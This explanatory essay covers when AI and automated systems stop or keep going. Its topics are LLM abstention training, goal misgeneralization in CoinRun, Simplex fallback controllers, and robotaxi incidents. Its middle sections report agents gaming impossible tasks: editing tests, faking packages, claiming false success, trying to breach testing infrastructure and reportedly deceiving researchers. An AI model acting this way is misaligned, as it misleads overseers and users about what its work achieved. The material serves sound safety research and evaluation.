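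These differences favor the training explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that size and accuracy on this test are strongly related among models whose parameters are public. But Jackson and colleagues found that models with higher overall intelligence do not reliably have lower hallucination rates. Larger models generally know more facts, but how often they decline to answer when they don't know seems to depend largely on choices their developers make.

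We can't tell from the pairs which choices made the difference. Google might have changed the rewards, the training examples or something else, so the pairs don't establish that benchmark scoring is the cause. Tülu 3 comes closer to testing the incentive argument, because abstention fell in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Zhou and colleagues also point out that developers had often penalized hedged answers, and that one group had set out to build models that were "never evasive".

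The incentive explanation concerns rewards during training, and a habit learned then may persist under different instructions. The explanation can therefore still hold even though many models guess on AA-Omniscience after being told that a wrong answer is worse than none. Kim and Jung raised the stated penalty for a wrong choice and similarly found that the models' behavior hardly changed.

Greater capability still explains part of the decline in abstention. Raw models wandered off the question, and later models stopped doing so partly because they were better at following it. No change in scoring would bring back halts of that kind. Capability may also affect which questions remain, because a strong model has already answered the easier ones. The rest may include many on which it is nearly right, which makes it harder to stop before it gives a wrong answer.

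Developers' incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking, so a developer who wants a high rank has some reason to discourage wild guesses. The index still rewards a model for answering when it is 60 percent sure, even though two in five of those answers will be wrong.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

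If training can remove abstention, it should also be able to restore it. The R-Tuning method finds training questions that a model can't answer and trains it to reply to them with an expression of ignorance. TruthRL uses rewards instead, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether such methods teach a model when to abstain. They noted that a model can lower its error rate at a given coverage only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

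Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a new method makes it abstain on 30. If 24 of those 30 answers would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 23 percent. If the method also corrects four of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 17 percent. Someone who saw only the drop from 23 to 17 percent might credit better abstention, although the model abstained no better than before.

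The researchers found this pattern in TruthRL. They compared it with the model before that training, plus an outside rule that withheld low-confidence answers, set so that both systems answered the same number of questions. When the rule measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave its words, only 59 percent of the withheld answers were wrong. When it instead measured whether the model's repeated answers to the same question agreed in meaning, 85 percent were wrong, compared with 84 percent for TruthRL. TruthRL still had the lower error rate, but only because its training had also improved its answers.

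Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining, and then added a probe to decide which answers to release. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this one's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. For example, when Qwen3-8B answered 78 percent of a set of trivia questions, 14.2 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 15.4 percent under TruthRL and 18.1 percent with a probe alone.

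Another advantage of the outside rule is that a designer can change its threshold at any time. In TruthRL, even retraining the model with different rewards hardly changed how often it answered. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to −0.5 raised the share of trivia questions that Qwen3-8B answered from 77 to only 79 percent.

The same experiments provide some support for the idea that becoming more capable makes models abstain less. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own signs of uncertainty, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right. But a new probe trained on the retrained model still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before, so the information was still in the network. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on factual questions, so the result may not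 hold for much larger models or for agents.

A probe can also stop a model before it has finished an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to estimate, after each word or word fragment, the chance that the final answer would be right. The system stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. On difficult mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time when it answered everything. When the system stopped it on 90 percent of the problems, 64 percent of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34 percent for simpler rules that abstained equally often. Like a fail-stop processor, the system halts before the error becomes visible, but more than a third of the answers it released were still wrong.

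Models can also learn to decide whether to attempt a question before they start solving it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a question and chooses between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. To find out which choice was right, the researchers let the model attempt each question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, but required at least three successes for multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is more likely.

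Before they were trained with rewards for choosing correctly, models tended to overestimate themselves. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's choices had an F1 score of 0.51, averaged over the two options. The training raised that score to 0.80, and the model still solved problems as well as before. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the training preserved about 100 percent of problem-solving ability on average.

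When the researchers used a cruder method, training the models simply to output the right choice for each example, the models kept on average only 34 percent of their ability in mathematics and 20 percent in science. The training labels also went out of date, because they described what the models could solve before they lost those skills. The reward-based results show that a model doesn't have to give up ability to learn its limits, though a developer who tried only the cruder method might conclude that it does.

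The training worked less well for larger models in some cases. On science questions, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.67 after reward training and the largest scored 0.57, although both had started at about 0.45. Yang and colleagues measured each model against its own ability, so the two models had different tasks. The larger one could solve more of the questions and had to pick out those it could not. Passing a question on also requires a stronger system to take it, and for the most capable model that would usually have to be a person.

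## Agents that stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal

When a language model gives a wrong answer instead of writing "I don't know", the reader can still decide what to do with it, but an agent acts on its own mistake. The argument's third premise is that wider generalization makes systems stop less often and act more capably when they continue. Whether they do act more capably depends on what happens to an agent's skills when conditions change.

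Sometimes an agent's skills fail. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It gave no sign of a failure, so it was not fail-stop, but it could do little harm because it could no longer do much. An agent that keeps its skills and uses them to pursue a different goal is not limited in this way.

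### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

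The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skillfully as before. The reward had been correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in every training level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one over the other. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

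To find out what the agent had learned instead, the researchers let it walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was there. The agent therefore walked away from the place its critic rated best, and neither the agent nor the critic had learned to value the coin.

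Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. This remedy is easy for a designer who knows what to vary, but a designer who thought of moving the coin would already have foreseen the problem. Shah and colleagues also recommend more varied training, and say its main weakness is that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation.

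A different training objective can make better use of rare examples. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in one of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs right and misses that coin still averages 9.99 points out of 10. Getting the coin would raise the average by only 0.01 points, so training that maximizes the average does little to correct the mistake. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. In the unusual level it is the full 10 points, so training that minimizes the worst regret focuses on that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximizes the average, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation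 of levels, but they did not always find the behavior the theorem describes. The approach can help only if the training process can generate the unusual level.

Researchers still can't predict well which goal an agent will pursue in new conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then recording which object they choose when both are present.

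### Whether the agent has a goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. A model is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it can be described as pursuing that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal instead.

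The agent with the colored spheres met this definition in another test. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. Although nobody had designed the agent to fail this way, it followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It received each penalty as part of its input and could in principle have used it to change course. Its score was a large negative number, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

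One objection is that no one has shown that this agent or the one in CoinRun has a goal. Hadshar (2023) notes in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* that researchers can observe only what such systems do, so they can't establish what goal, if any, a system has learned. The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of moving right and jumping over things.

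Shah and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Hadshar considers a similar reply, that a sufficiently capable system is misaligned in practice if it behaves as though it had the wrong goal, whatever is going on inside it. For example, if an agent cancels someone's reservation, that person is no better off if the agent was only following a habit.

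The distinction between a habit and a goal still matters for prediction, because a habit should stop working when circumstances change enough, while a system that pursues a goal should find another way to reach it. Langosco and colleagues propose measuring the difference by comparing two explanations of a system's path, one in which it was trying to reach some place and one in which it was a device with a fixed response to each position. In a small grid world, one simulated policy went skillfully to where the goal had been during training, and the ​calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7 percent for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't yet be applied to a language-model agent.

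In 2023, Hadshar found that the examples of goal misgeneralization were few and open to interpretation. All came from demonstrations, and none was harmful in itself. Later tests have more closely resembled ordinary work.

### Tasks that can't be done as specified

An impossible task is a good way to check whether an agent will stop, because the agent can appear to succeed only by using a method that the instructions did not allow. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing programming problems. For example, an agent might be told to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails this test, so the agent can pass only by violating the instructions.

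The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. On problems from large software projects, GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other and on 76 percent of those with a single wrong expected value. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of smaller problems with a single wrong value.

The agents used four methods to pass the tests. Some edited the tests or wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected result. Others created an object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded, or had the program count how often a test called it so that it could give different answers to the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which a designer can prevent by making the files read-only. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, so blocking one would have left them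 the other three.

More capable models generally cheated more often in these experiments, as expected from the premise. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so greater capability does not necessarily lead to more cheating.

Newer models can behave in the same way. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested agents that prepare a computer to run a piece of software by installing every package it needs and then running its tests. In the impossible tasks, one package was available only from a private server that the agent couldn't access. Without extra safeguards, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got the tests to pass in all 16 runs and never ended a run by honestly reporting failure. The tests could pass only if the agent created a substitute for the package or altered the tests.

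Matter tested whether agents faked the package because they took the instruction to make the tests pass literally. In an earlier comparison, it asked agents only to report whether the tests passed. They faked the package in all 24 runs, the same result as with the original wording.

An explicit prohibition helped somewhat. When Matter added a rule against substitutes to the instructions of an existing agent called SetupX, the agent faked the package in 15 of 24 runs, refused in five and ran out of steps in four. In one of the 15 runs, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it should report the problem, but then described the fake as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and built it.

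The same persistence can be useful. Matter removed publicly available components from three real software projects, and SetupX found and restored all of them. In a fourth project, the missing item was a secret key. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match, which produced a false success. A simple installation script would probably have failed in all four projects.

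Hacking tests give an agent more room to do damage. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, describes exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system within stated limits. All the models sometimes tried to go outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs. The figures are minimum estimates because the automated monitor that labeled the runs may have missed some attempts.

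A configuration mistake made one exercise impossible. The model attempting it wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service, trying to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage because the infrastructure was well protected.

AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to training. But it also notes that more capable models may find methods that are more damaging or harder to detect, so the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same. This is better evidence that more capable models act more competently when they keep going than that they stop less often.

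None of these tests can show whether the models learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, as the CoinRun agent did. Developers may instead have mistakenly rewarded passing tests even when the work was fake, a problem called specification gaming. The agent behaves the same way in either case, but developers would have to vary the training situations to fix the first problem and correct the reward to fix the second.

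Developers have also seen such problems before release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) said the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and go beyond its assigned tasks.

### Whether wider competence reduces total harm

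Someone could accept all this evidence and still prefer the more general machine, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two machines each receive 500 tasks that their designers did not foresee:

| Machine | Tasks completed correctly | Halts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 450 | 50 |
| General | 475 | 0 | 25 |

The general machine never halts, but it makes 25 errors to the narrow machine's 50. It does more total harm only if its average error is more than twice as harmful as the narrow machine's.

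This comparison leaves out the cost of the 450 halts and the value of the 475 completed tasks. If each halt costs c and each completed task is worth b, the general machine is worse only if

g > 2n + 18c + 19b

Even if the completed tasks are worth nothing, the required ratio rises from 2 to 3.8 if a halt is a tenth as bad as a narrow machine's error. The objection is therefore strong, and a low halting rate is not enough to show that a machine is dangerous.

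The outcome depends on the ratio of g to n, which the tests that gave agents impossible tasks did not measure. Those tests counted how often agents cheated, not how much harm each instance of cheating would have done.

An error does more harm the longer it goes undiscovered. A developer may lose an hour when an installation script stops with a message, but may build on the result for weeks when an agent fakes the package and the tests pass. The developer can't reliably find out by asking the agent afterwards, because the models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

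Skill matters too, since a weak agent may have no way around an obstacle. But even a skilled agent can do only as much damage as its access allows. The agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026 could do so because its access allowed it, and the loss was so severe because it could also reach the backups. The same model with read-only access might have made the same error of judgment and done almost no harm. The ratio is therefore a property of the whole installation, including its permissions and backups, rather than of the model.

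Rare disasters make the ratio hard to estimate. Suppose 24 of the general machine's 25 errors do one unit of harm each and the last does 100. Its errors do 124 units of harm in total, compared with 50 for a narrow machine that makes 50 errors of one unit each. Anyone who examined only the 24 small errors would conclude that the general machine was about twice as safe. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* therefore recommends weighting each failure by the harm it would cause instead of counting failures, and judging systems by their worst behavior.

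There are also reasons to expect a lower ratio. A narrow machine's errors can be enormous, as they were with Knight Capital's router. A general agent may understand that an action would hurt someone and avoid it, which the router could not. If both have the same access to the same market, the general agent's errors need not be worse.

However, people tend to give more work to a machine that can do more, so the number of tasks may not stay at 500. With 5,000 tasks and the same error rate, the general machine would make 250 errors. Those would do more total harm than the narrow machine's 50 if each did more than a fifth as much. The general machine would also complete 4,750 tasks, so a fair comparison would include the value of those tasks and the errors people would have made doing them.

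### Agents that ask for help

A general machine could keep most of its advantage if it asked a human mentor about the tasks it would otherwise get wrong. The bar owner who predicted fights shows what such an agent could guarantee. Suppose the CoinRun agent kept both "get the coin" and "go right" as possible goals. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, both goals would lead to the same moves, and the agent could continue without help. When the coin first appeared elsewhere, the goals would require different moves, so the agent would ask the mentor, and one answer would rule out "go right".

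Like the bar owner, the agent would ask fewer questions than it has possible goals and would never act on a wrong goal, provided the intended goal is on its list, the mentor always answers correctly, and the agent can wait for an answer. The gym agent, for example, would have needed "book me in without taking anyone's place" on its list.

Shah and colleagues suggest a version of this for neural networks, in which many trained models replace the list. They warn that it needs a lot of computation and may defer to people too often if all the models have to agree.

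An agent can also learn to ask questions without learning when they are useful. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknown letters. It then correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Its behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

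In experiments with impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents request human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the large software tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a relatively small loss of performance on solvable tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models with a tool for reporting problems to human reviewers. According to Matter's summary, the models cheated in 23.6 percent of runs without the tool and 15.0 percent with it. Adding a written policy against cheating reduced the rate to 5.3 percent, with no detectable drop in completed tasks. When the agents reported a defect in a task, their diagnosis was right 99.4 percent of the time.

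Matter tried the same tool on the missing packages. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a fake under some of the conditions:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| Reporting tool and policy that names substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| Strict instruction to stop, without the tool | 3 | 0 |
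| Strict instruction and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The tool alone changed nothing because neither model ever used it. The agents also needed a rule that named the exact shortcut, which someone has to foresee. With the strict instruction alone, Qwen3.5-Plus usually avoided cheating, but in the 13 runs without a fake, it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When reporting the problem ended the run, it did so in 15 of 16 runs and reached the limit in the other.

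How an agent connects to its tools also made a difference. Matter added the most successful combination to the instructions of another existing agent, Repo2Run, and all 16 runs still ended with a fake. Making the report a built-in tool reduced the number of fakes to 13. All 16 runs ended with a report and none with a fake only after Matter also replaced the original instructions, which emphasized passing tests more. In SetupX, the built-in tool was enough for the same result.

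These agents asked no unnecessary questions on the experiment's one solvable project, but its setup instructions were clear, and ordinary requests are often vaguer. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* warns that an agent could earn a perfect score for avoiding unwanted actions by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions without doing the job. A useful measure therefore has to count both the questions an agent asks and the errors they prevent.

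Suppose the general machine asks the mentor about 50 of the 500 tasks in the example, including 20 of the 25 it would have got wrong. If the mentor answers correctly, five errors remain. The general machine would then do more harm in total only if its errors were, on average, more than ten times as harmful as a narrow machine's. If it picks the 50 tasks at random, it will prevent two or three errors on average, and the required ratio will rise only from 2, without any questions, to about 2.2.

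## Adding a stop from outside, and when stopping does harm

An agent that asks for help can avoid only the errors it asks about. Engineers who build physical machines often want a stop that doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. They leave the learned system unchanged and add a second, much simpler system that can override it. This method is most likely to work on physical machines, because speed and distance are easy to measure and engineers can calculate how much warning a stop requires. Physical machines are therefore a good test of the premise that abstention added afterwards restores only part of what was lost.

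### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine and can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A high-assurance controller may perform less well, but its designers can guarantee that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the high-performance controller's proposed commands. It switches to the high-assurance controller when those commands could lead to danger, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

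*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the high-assurance controller only has to maintain or recover safety. It can therefore be simple. In a delivery van, for example, the fallback has to brake reliably but doesn't have to deliver anything. Schneider's fail-stop processor, by contrast, compares copies of the same program, so any mistake in the program is in every copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason for combining components that work in different ways.

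*GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers normally ran new, sophisticated control software but could fall back on simpler rules based on those of the older 747. Both controllers were programmed, but engineers now apply the same arrangement to learned controllers.

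### How early the switch must come

Suppose a learned system drives a car at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the car needs this distance to stop:

v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 meters

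The decision module must therefore switch at least 30 meters before the obstacle, and in practice slightly earlier, because it checks the distance only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, a car that is 31 meters away at one check will be 29.5 meters away at the next, which is too late. The learned system might also accelerate between checks. If it can gain 2 meters per second every second, the module has to switch at about 32.2 meters.

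With this rule, the car will stop in time even if the learned system has mistaken the obstacle for a shadow. The guarantee doesn't require new inputs to resemble the training data, as the guarantees for selective prediction often do. But it does depend on the numbers in the calculation:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 15 m/s on a dry road | 30 m |
| 15 m/s on a wet road, with half the deceleration | 52.5 m |
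| 30 m/s on a dry road | 105 m |
| 15 m/s on a dry road, with a person who takes 5 seconds to start braking | 97.5 m |

If the engineers assume a dry road and the road is wet, a car that switches at 30 meters will hit the obstacle at 10.6 meters per second. If they always assume a wet road, the fallback will brake on dry days for obstacles that the learned system could have handled. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this drawback in general terms in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. The complex controller can act freely only within the region where engineers have certified that the fallback can still recover. They enlarge the region by preparing several fallback controllers and calculating the limits for the current conditions while the machine runs. In their tests on mobile robots, this kept a controller that had learned by imitation within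 safe limits. A car using this method would need a way to determine whether the road is wet.

### What the method needs

The calculation assumes a limit the machine can measure, a fallback engineers can trust, and a safe state the fallback can reach in time.

The limit is often the hardest part to provide. A decision module can measure the distance to an obstacle only if some sensor has detected the obstacle. If the module relies on the same learned detector that misses unicyclists, it will calculate that the road is clear. One remedy is a separate, simpler sensor system that detects when something is on the road without identifying it. Engineers also have to design the switching rule for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

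When all three conditions hold, the premise about added abstention is too pessimistic. An added brake can make a learned driving system stop more reliably than many programmed machines do, and a similar addition would have helped the Boeing 737 MAX. The premise is more accurate for hazards that nobody has expressed as a limit and for machines with no safe place to stop.

### Where a car may drive and how it should give up

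A driverless car can't have a certified response to every situation, so its developers restrict the conditions it drives in. The conditions it is designed to work in are called its operational design domain. The definition in SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving (last revised in 2021), includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of the domain for each company it permits to operate.

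SAE J3016 also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A driverless car has to reach this condition by itself. The word "minimal" means that some risk remains, so even the best available stop may be dangerous. Stolte and colleagues note that the technical report ISO/TR 4804 therefore requires a fail-safe automated vehicle to reach a safe state as well as a minimal risk condition.

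The robotaxi company Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, ranked its cars' internal faults by how much driving ability remained. A regulatory filing, Cruise (2024), lists the planned responses:

| Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Needs maintenance but causes no hazard | Works until the end of its shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to base |
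| Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers out of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car has the least choice about where to stop when its fault is most serious. A total failure in the middle lane of a freeway would leave it stationary in fast traffic.

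Regulators can also narrow a system's operating domain after deployment. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways because they had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then paused it throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

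A map is enough to enforce that ban, because it shows which roads are freeways. A narrower ban on construction zones would have left more of the service running, but a car can obey it only if it recognizes the zone or someone has reported it. Weather limits have the same weakness. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the same week, Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there. A domain works best as a stop when its boundary doesn't depend on the learned system's perception.

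### Standards for hazards without a fault

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It doesn't cover a camera model that misses a unicyclist even though every part works. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the specification or in performance. The specification is insufficient if nobody considered unicyclists, and performance is insufficient if low sun blinds a camera that the designers expected to work at sunset. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep because the car steers itself.

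ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They must also search for unknown hazards through tests and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This search is necessary because a list of dangers is never complete, as the engineers of Ariane 5 learned when they lost a rocket.

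ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It builds on both earlier standards and covers insufficient outputs from an AI component as well as hardware faults and systematic errors. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is more provisional than a full international standard. In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint process standard for learned components in late 2026, according to *GURU*.

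These documents mostly prescribe how to look for hazards and what evidence to collect. They can't supply the limit or the safe state for a particular machine. *Safety*, a companion chapter to *Planning for Mistakes*, says that a rigorous process can give confidence that developers have anticipated many hazards, but that no method of analysis guarantees they have found them all.

### Cruise: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

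On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise included in its filing.

The pedestrian landed about 0.8 seconds before the second impact, when the car was traveling at roughly 19 miles per hour (8.5 meters per second), so she was less than 7 meters ahead. Assuming the delay and deceleration from the braking example, a car at that speed needs about 11.5 meters to stop, so a Simplex switch of that kind could not have prevented the collision. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

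The car lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, but it still detected that something occupied the space ahead and began to brake. After the impact, its software had to decide what kind of collision had happened:

1. The laser sensors could see little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane.
2. The collision detection system therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact.
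3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact the planned response was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
5. The car had been stationary for only about a twentieth of a second when it moved off again. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 meters) and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

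A check for mechanical faults finally stopped the car after the more elaborate system had chosen the wrong maneuver. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault that required an immediate stop. The check was a simple comparison of wheel speeds and used no information about pedestrians.

Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because it takes a damaged car out of traffic. But the choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the same picture of the surroundings that had just proved wrong, so the fallback was not independent in the way Simplex requires. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realized an impact had occurred and investigated before driving on.

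Some definitions of "fail-safe" in Stolte and colleagues' survey require a system that has reached its safe state to stay there until some additional measure, such as an external reset, releases it. If the car had needed a remote operator's permission to move after any collision with a person or unidentified object, the error about the side of impact would have mattered much less. But such a rule would also leave cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps.

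Cruise chose a narrower repair. The *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and states that, with the new software, the car would have stayed stopped on October 2. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a problem that rare, so it is a good example of the unknown hazards in ISO 21448.

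### Waymo: many cautious stops at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

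In a later filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and employees or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars that waited for permission at a dark light.

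According to the city, some of the stops hindered emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records undercount such incidents and that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

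Each car had done roughly what advocates of abstention recommend. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. The design relied on requests for help being rare and spread out, but the power cut made many cars uncertain at once.

Suppose 20 remote employees answer robotaxis' requests for help, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 2,400 an hour. At 2,000 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. If requests rise by half, to 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The stopped cars then hold up others, which may also need help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that this is hard to resolve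 if the company treats each car as independent.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that runtime monitors, too, mainly check local conditions such as the risk of a collision, not whether the larger task is still feasible. A car waiting at an intersection can pass every local check while blocking an ambulance behind it. Whether stopping is safe depends on the street and on how many other cars have stopped.

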